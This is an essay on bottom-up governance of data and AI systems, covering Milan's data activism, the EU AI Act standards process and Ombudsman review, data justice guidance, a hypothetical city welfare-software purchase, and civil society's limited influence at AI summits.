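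But the companies that wanted to use ISO/IEC 42001 failed, because the Commission ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. The Commission also reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and it can refuse to give any finished standard legal effect. So a public authority still makes the final decision, which fits ten Oever and Milan's view that power does not determine the result.

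#### Trade unions and the Ombudsman

Trade unions take part through the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which has chaired the inclusiveness group since the group began in January 2023. In June 2025 the ETUC's task force met to review the drafts on risk management and quality management and submitted comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The confederation has no vote, and the EU gives it an average of 366,000 euros a year for all its standards work, not just AI. Natalia Giorgi, who represents it, accepts that standards are useful for technical detail but objects to leaving fundamental rights to private organisations.

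Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission answered that the work needs industry expertise, that companies are the main users of the standards, and that its usual conflict-of-interest rules would exclude the firms that make AI systems. In an annex, CEN and CENELEC confirmed that working documents should be shared only with the bodies that cooperate in their work. They pointed to a public enquiry on each finished draft, and to a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers.

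In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, still considered transparency a significant problem. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's highest court had required public access to finished standards but had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She closed the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that its review of their work was meaningful, but she suggested ways to make the process more transparent.

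The Ombudsman's decision weakens any claim that companies are writing the rules unsupervised. It is a weaker reply to someone with Milan's views, because the Ombudsman examined whether the Commission had done its job within the existing system, while Milan would question whether that system is good enough when unions can comment but not vote.

Papaevangelou, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) reach conclusions close to Milan's in *Shared responsibility, unequal power*, a study of who does what under four EU digital laws, including the AI Act. They conclude that inviting all "stakeholders" to take part tends to favour industry and technical experts over public-interest groups, because it ignores differences in resources.

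More seats for civil society might not be enough, however. *Standardised bias?* reports that some commentators see a dilemma for the standards bodies, which arguably lack the legitimacy to settle questions of value themselves but may never find consensus among opposed interests. A committee with more trade unionists would be fairer, but it might find it harder to agree on how much bias is too much, which is a reason for a parliament to decide.

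### What Milan has said about AI

Milan has said little directly about AI, and most of it concerns the use of AI in governing people. In their editorial *Latin American Perspectives on Datafication and Artificial intelligence*, Treré and Milan (2021) wrote that "intelligent systems" increasingly challenge democracies. They said citizens hope AI will improve society and fear that companies and the state will intrude further into private life. They also extended their argument against universalism to AI, which in their view affects people everywhere but "lands distinctly in different societies".

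Besides the point about opacity, her 2024 commentary draws on Louise Amoore's argument that deep learning generates new norms of what a good or normal society looks like, and adds that citizens rarely have a say in it. The description of DATAGOV that the University of Amsterdam (2024) published in April of that year has one sentence on generative AI, which says that generative AI and the pandemic are speeding up the digital transition and so helping regulatory data infrastructures to spread. These statements do not address catastrophic risk from AI or whether AI companies can regulate themselves, so her view of either cannot be inferred from them.

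The Global Data Justice project claims more broadly that governing AI means governing data. This fits Milan's cases well, since someone who controlled which of the 17 databases SyRI could use would have controlled most of what it could do. The claim is less convincing for a general-purpose model that can break into computer networks. Rules about training data might reduce that ability, but a regulator would still have to test the finished model and decide who may use it.

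### Decisions that need speed or secrecy

Such tests pose a serious difficulty for governance from below, because few people can carry them out and some of the results would be dangerous to publish. Emergencies also pose a difficulty, since a health minister who sees infections doubling every few days has to act before anyone can organise a consultation.

Suppose an AI company publishes a report arguing that its newest model is safe, and lets an outside evaluator read the internal records behind it. The evaluator learns from the records that the company's monitoring misses more than the report suggests. The evaluator can tell the public this, but the company insists on removing the details because, it says, they would help competitors or attackers.

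A citizens' panel that saw only the published report would think the monitoring was better than it is, so there is a strong case for expert access. But the example also counts against leaving everything to experts and companies, because the firm under review has a large say in what everyone else can read.

The need for speed and secrecy justifies keeping some decisions away from the public, such as the design of a hacking test, the handling of dangerous results and the first days of an emergency response. It does not justify excluding people from decisions about how much risk is acceptable, who appoints the evaluators, what a company may redact, or when emergency powers expire. A parliament can settle most of these in advance, and people can have a reasonable opinion on them without knowing how to run the test. A very capable model could affect almost everyone, so the "affected community"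 is close to the whole electorate, which parliament may represent better than any civil society group.

Most of Milan's own cases are much less urgent. SyRI operated for about six years, which was ample time to consult claimants. Investigators had some reason for secrecy, because publishing the list of warning signs would help people who cheat. But they could have kept the list secret and still told people that the system existed and let them challenge a score.

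The experts drafting the AI standards have been slow. Companies have had a central role in the committee, and its work is so late that the Commission has considered issuing guidance to fill the gap. The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 alone delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. Engineers have to work out how to measure a system's error rate, but they have no special authority on how many honest claimants a government may wrongly refuse to stop one fraud.

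## What governance from below would consist of

Milan's work on data activism describes how people who object to a data system can act without a formal role in overseeing it. They can resist the collection of data, use data to make claims, and build alternatives. Little of this is governance in the strict sense, because activists can rarely change a rule themselves, but it is how people without formal power have tried to influence the rules so far.

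### Resisting data and using it

In *The Alternative Epistemologies of Data Activism* (2016), Milan and Lonneke van der Velden distinguish reactive from proactive data activism. Reactive activists try to limit what data others can collect. They encrypt their messages, train human rights defenders to do the same, and campaign for stricter laws. In October 2020 a coalition of European groups launched Reclaim Your Face, a campaign against facial recognition in public places. Early the next year it opened a European Citizens' Initiative, a formal petition that needs a million signatures. Even a successful initiative only obliges the European Commission to consider the request and explain its answer.

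Proactive activists gather or reuse data to support a political claim. In Argentina, the #NiUnaMenos movement ("not one woman less") created a national index of sexist violence, a database that documents the killings of women, to bring the issue into public debate. Milan discusses this example in her essay in *Datafication from Below* (Pellegrino, Söderberg and Milan, 2019). She places proactive and reactive activists on a continuum and thinks they tend to have different attitudes to the state. Proactive activists are mostly reformers who want the state to do better, while reactive ones tend to distrust institutions as accomplices in surveillance. A reactive group might well refuse to sit on a welfare office's advisory panel, and this would be consistent with governance from below if the panel's main effect was to make the system look respectable.

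Davide Beraldo and Milan (2019) added another distinction, between data as a "stake", what people fight over, and data as part of a "repertoire", the tools they fight with. Images of people's faces are the stake in Reclaim Your Face, and the coalition campaigned over them with a conventional petition. For #NiUnaMenos the stake is women's lives, and the database belongs to the repertoire along with street protest. This distinction does not always match the one between reactive and proactive types. After the 2016 election in the United States, more than 175 volunteers set out to archive federal environmental data that they thought were at risk under Donald Trump. Data were the stake, but the volunteers wanted to keep them in circulation.

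Building alternatives often starts where the state has left a gap. During the pandemic the Brazilian group Brasil.IO in effect did the work of a statistical office, compiling case and death counts from hundreds of local health bulletins, often by hand. It released its software so that others could reuse the figures. This form of action is of limited use to someone whom a welfare system has wrongly turned down, because volunteers cannot pay unemployment benefit.

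Milan also writes in her essay that before people can act politically on data, they need a critical awareness of the injustice they live with, an idea she takes from Paulo Freire. They need enough data literacy to work with data or protect themselves from surveillance, and they must be able to imagine an alternative, which surveillance realism makes difficult. Milan concedes that data issues had not fully entered social movements' agendas, and suggests connecting them with things people already care about, such as health care and tax.

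### What DATACTIVE can show

Much of the evidence for this account comes from Milan's DATACTIVE project. CORDIS's *Civil rights and wrongs* reports that the team interviewed 250 activists, human rights defenders and digital rights advocates in depth, observed them in person and online, and used data mining. They wanted to learn what people say about data, what they do with it, and how algorithms mediate both.

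The results include Beraldo and Milan's distinction and the findings on data poverty. The team also studied how the pandemic made people less cautious about privacy.

These methods suit a study of what activists do and why, but they cannot show how often activists change policy, because the researchers started from people who were already campaigning. If ten interviewees describe a victory, nobody can tell whether that is ten out of 20 campaigns or ten out of 500. A better test would start from decisions. A researcher could take 100 government purchases of welfare software, record which ones met organised opposition, and compare their outcomes with the rest. That comparison would still be imperfect, since campaigners may target purchases that are already in trouble.

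CORDIS does not credit the project with any policy changes, and Milan's stated hopes for it were modest. She wanted more people to "play with data" and different groups of activists to learn from one another.

### Buen vivir with data

Milan and Treré come closest to a constructive programme in their Digital New Deal essay, which draws on three Latin American traditions.

Critical ecology comes from movements such as Brazil's landless workers and the international peasants' network Vía Campesina, which treat poverty and environmental damage as one problem. Applied to data, it means counting the energy digital systems use and asking why poorer countries depend on technology from richer ones. In liberation pedagogy, Freire's approach to education, people learn to understand their situation by acting to change it. The anthropologist Arturo Escobar coined the term "autonomous design" for the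 idea that communities should design technologies and policies around their own ways of life instead of adapting to what the market offers.

The essay brings these together under *buen vivir*, an Andean indigenous philosophy whose name roughly means "living well". In this philosophy, the rights of individuals cannot be separated from those of communities and nature. Feminism, environmentalism and Western criticism of capitalism have also shaped it, so Milan and Treré, following the scholar Eduardo Gudynas, deny that it is a return to an idyllic past. Their "buen vivir with data" consists of joining social questions to ecological ones, making decisions through dialogue with the people concerned, and practising local care and solidarity that respects differences.

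Milan and Treré acknowledge that Ecuador wrote buen vivir into its constitution as a set of rights in 2008 and then handled the pandemic catastrophically. They see a gap between principle and policy in Bolivia as well. They conclude that buen vivir must become concrete policies and regulations. But they offer it as a "launchpad" for thinking rather than a blueprint, and do not name an institution that would put it into practice.

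### An illustration: a city buys welfare software

In an invented example, a city plans to spend 2 million euros over five years on software that ranks benefit claims for fraud checks. The essay leaves much open about how to govern such a system, so the requirements below are inferences from it, not proposals by Milan and Treré.

Critical ecology would apply before the city invited bids. Environmental groups and the city's technicians would join claimants in asking how much energy the software uses and how hard it would be to leave the supplier. The city would have to pay for an independent estimate and be willing to reject a bid because of it.

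Liberation pedagogy would also start early, with claimants and caseworkers meeting while the city could still change what it was buying the software for. They might conclude that the software should look for people who are missing out on benefits. Paying 20 claimants 20 euros an hour for ten three-hour meetings would cost 12,000 euros. Childcare and travel, at 30 euros per person per meeting, would add 6,000 euros, and 20 days of an independent engineer's time, at 800 euros a day, would add 16,000. The total of 34,000 euros is 1.7% of the contract, so the expense is a poor reason to leave claimants out.

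Autonomous design requires much more. Claimants would control part of the 2 million euros and commission a service themselves, or decide to have no ranking at all. Two neighbourhoods might then choose different procedures, which would be hard to reconcile with a welfare law that guarantees equal treatment. Care and solidarity are cheaper to provide. From the system's first day, the city could fund the neighbours and charities who already help people with their forms, and let them report errors to someone with the authority to switch the system off.

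The power to stop the software depends on the terms of the contract. If the city has signed for five years without a break clause, stopping could cost it most of the 2 million euros, so the council will probably ignore the claimants' objection. A short pilot with a right to cancel would make it affordable to act on that objection. There is also a democratic argument against letting 20 unelected people overrule an elected council. One compromise would let the panel suspend the software for three months, after which the council could restart it only by holding a public vote and giving its reasons.

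Milan and Treré specify no budget or veto, so their essay is compatible with all of these arrangements, including the weakest, such as a mayor holding a single evening meeting.

### From principles to guidance

A separate project, Advancing Data Justice, produced more practical answers. In 2021, the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, chose the Alan Turing Institute in London to lead it. The researchers conducted more than 120 interviews and 12 workshops across five continents, according to AI Standards Hub's *Advancing data justice*. Twelve partner organisations, including Internet Bolivia and AfroLeadership, contributed reports on what data justice would mean in particular places.

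The project shares Milan's aim of moving beyond European and North American assumptions, though it is not hers. In their literature review, *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022) acknowledge, however, that an attempt to broaden the field from a mainly Western academic setting could preserve the division between North and South that it is meant to overcome.

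The team organised its advice under six "pillars": power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge. It wrote separate guides for policymakers, developers and affected communities. *Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), the guide for developers, covers a system from the decision to commission it to monitoring after launch. It is also meant for organisations that buy technology, so it would apply to the city as well as to its supplier.

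*Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2025) is more useful here in its version for policymakers, which provides for public involvement at every stage, from setting the agenda to evaluating the results. It describes four levels of engagement, in which officials inform people, consult them on questions the officials have already chosen, share decisions with them as partners, or "empower" them to make decisions, for example through a citizens' jury. The guide recommends offering payment, childcare and transport so that more people can take part. It also tells policymakers to ask how far communities can contest, revise or prohibit a data system, which covers the city's hardest question.

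But the officials choose the level of engagement. Leslie and colleagues warn that engagement can be "cosmetic" and want it to be proportionate to the risks. A welfare office that fears criticism can still decide that its software needs only a consultation. The guide asks officials to document their reasons, which at least gives critics something to challenge, but the guide has no legal force, so an office can ignore it.

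### Who speaks for a community

Someone could falsely claim to speak for claimants, and neither the essay nor the guides can prevent this. Johan Söderberg, whose essay appears alongside Milan's in *Datafication from Below*, argues that anyone promoting a message will try to present it as coming from below, because society trusts people who seem to speak from there. In the 1950s a doctor in a white coat could reassure smokers, but today a patient group is often more persuasive. The supplier of the city's software could similarly fund a "claimants' association" that praises faster payments.

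Söderberg concludes that scholars cannot take a speaker's claim to be marginal on trust, and need facts to tell real outsiders from fake ones. Who funds an association is an obvious fact to check first. His own remedy is to reconsider the discredited idea of the party vanguard, which is harder to recommend to a city council.

Genuine members of a community also disagree with one another. EngageMedia, one of the project's partners, studied how people in Indonesia and the Philippines experience digitisation. New Mandala's *Techno-politics of data justice* reports that some welcomed it as the way forward, while others feared it would worsen social problems. The developers' guide therefore advises looking for inequalities within communities, which are "rarely homogeneous".

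The city could avoid part of the problem by drawing panel members by lot from the list of claimants, so that nobody had to pose as a spokesperson. But a lottery would miss people who had never got onto the list, and they may have the most to say about what kept them off it. Twelve of the 20 places might therefore go to claimants chosen by lot and eight to people found through shelters and migrant groups. The panel would still be unelected, which is another reason to let the council override it in public.

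### Participation under authoritarian rule

All of this assumes a council that voters can remove and claimants who can criticise it safely. Akbari (2024), in *The politics of data justice*, objects that data justice projects concentrate on participatory "solutions" and seldom discuss what participation means in authoritarian states. She adds that they treat people as decision-makers whom datafication has not changed. In her view, many participatory approaches only let people leave a system or complain from within it, a choice the economist Albert Hirschman called exit or voice.

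Under an authoritarian government, both options may be unavailable. A citizen cannot easily leave a compulsory identity system, and joining a panel on police cameras would identify critics to the police. Such governments may welcome participation that doesn't threaten them. *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* cites Maerz's argument that authoritarian regimes use online government services to gain legitimacy by simulating transparency and participation without real accountability.

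Akbari's alternative begins with the claim that datafication dehumanises people and that privacy and data protection are inadequate responses. She wants to turn standard digital literacy lessons into a liberating education in Freire's sense. Milan and Treré also draw on Freire, so they can accept much of this. They disagree with her mainly about whether inviting people to take part in decisions is a good place to start.

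Data activism may survive where formal participation fails. *Spatial|Data Justice*, Akbari's (2019) earlier work on Iran, presented participation in "small data" projects as a way to resist the injustices of big data systems, especially in undemocratic settings. Early in the pandemic, Chinese volunteers used the software site GitHub, which the censors had not blocked, to preserve records of the experiences of people in affected communities. Such projects can protect people or preserve evidence, but they do not give anyone a share in governing, and their organisers may run serious risks. The forms of action that Milan describes therefore apply more widely than her proposal for shared decisions, which requires some existing democracy.

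### Consultation without power

Democracies also invite people to speak and then ignore them. In *Understanding Civic Participation and Realizing Data Justice*, Fenton (2023) argues that citizens are excluded from democratic processes in general, so scholars should not treat their exclusion from data systems as a separate technical problem. A city council that never listens to poor residents about housing is unlikely to start listening when it sets up a panel on software.

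The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 is a recent and much larger case. It was the first global AI summit held outside the rich countries, and it offered a good deal of access. The Indian government set up working groups, accredited events in advance, put civil society sessions on the main programme and admitted the general public. More than 90 countries signed the final declaration, which recognised the principle of involving many kinds of stakeholder.

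Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, argue that this access brought little influence. The discussions among academics and civil society were barely connected to the decisions. Civil society could not attend on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and senior executives were there. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues call this a "participation paradox", because organisers increasingly invite civil society to speak on panels but do not let it help set the agenda.

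All four work for organisations that want a larger role at these summits, and they do not trace what happened to particular proposals. They also credit wider engagement across the summits with helping to bring equity and inclusivity into the discussion. This is a kind of influence, but a weak one when the resulting commitments are voluntary and nobody tracks them.

Besides exclusion, the breadth of the summit was probably also a cause. The advocacy group Global Partners Digital (GPD) complains about it in *The AI Governance Void* (2026), as well as about the Indian government's closeness to technology companies. The programme covered almost every AI topic, which made it hard to build a coalition around any of them. Groups that had not agreed on what to ask for would have gained little from a seat in the main hall. GPD wants civil society to concentrate on a few goals that are achievable within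 two years, such as red lines for certain uses of AI and standard ways to report incidents.

Hickok and colleagues suggest remedies for the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. They want a body that provides continuity between hosts, a way to monitor commitments, a standard process for handling outside contributions, and sessions where governments, companies and civil society deliberate together. With these changes, a group could at least find out what happened to its proposal.

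The city signs the contract, so it can insist on a clause that lets its claimants suspend the software. A summit host has no comparable power to share, because summit commitments do not bind the governments that make them.
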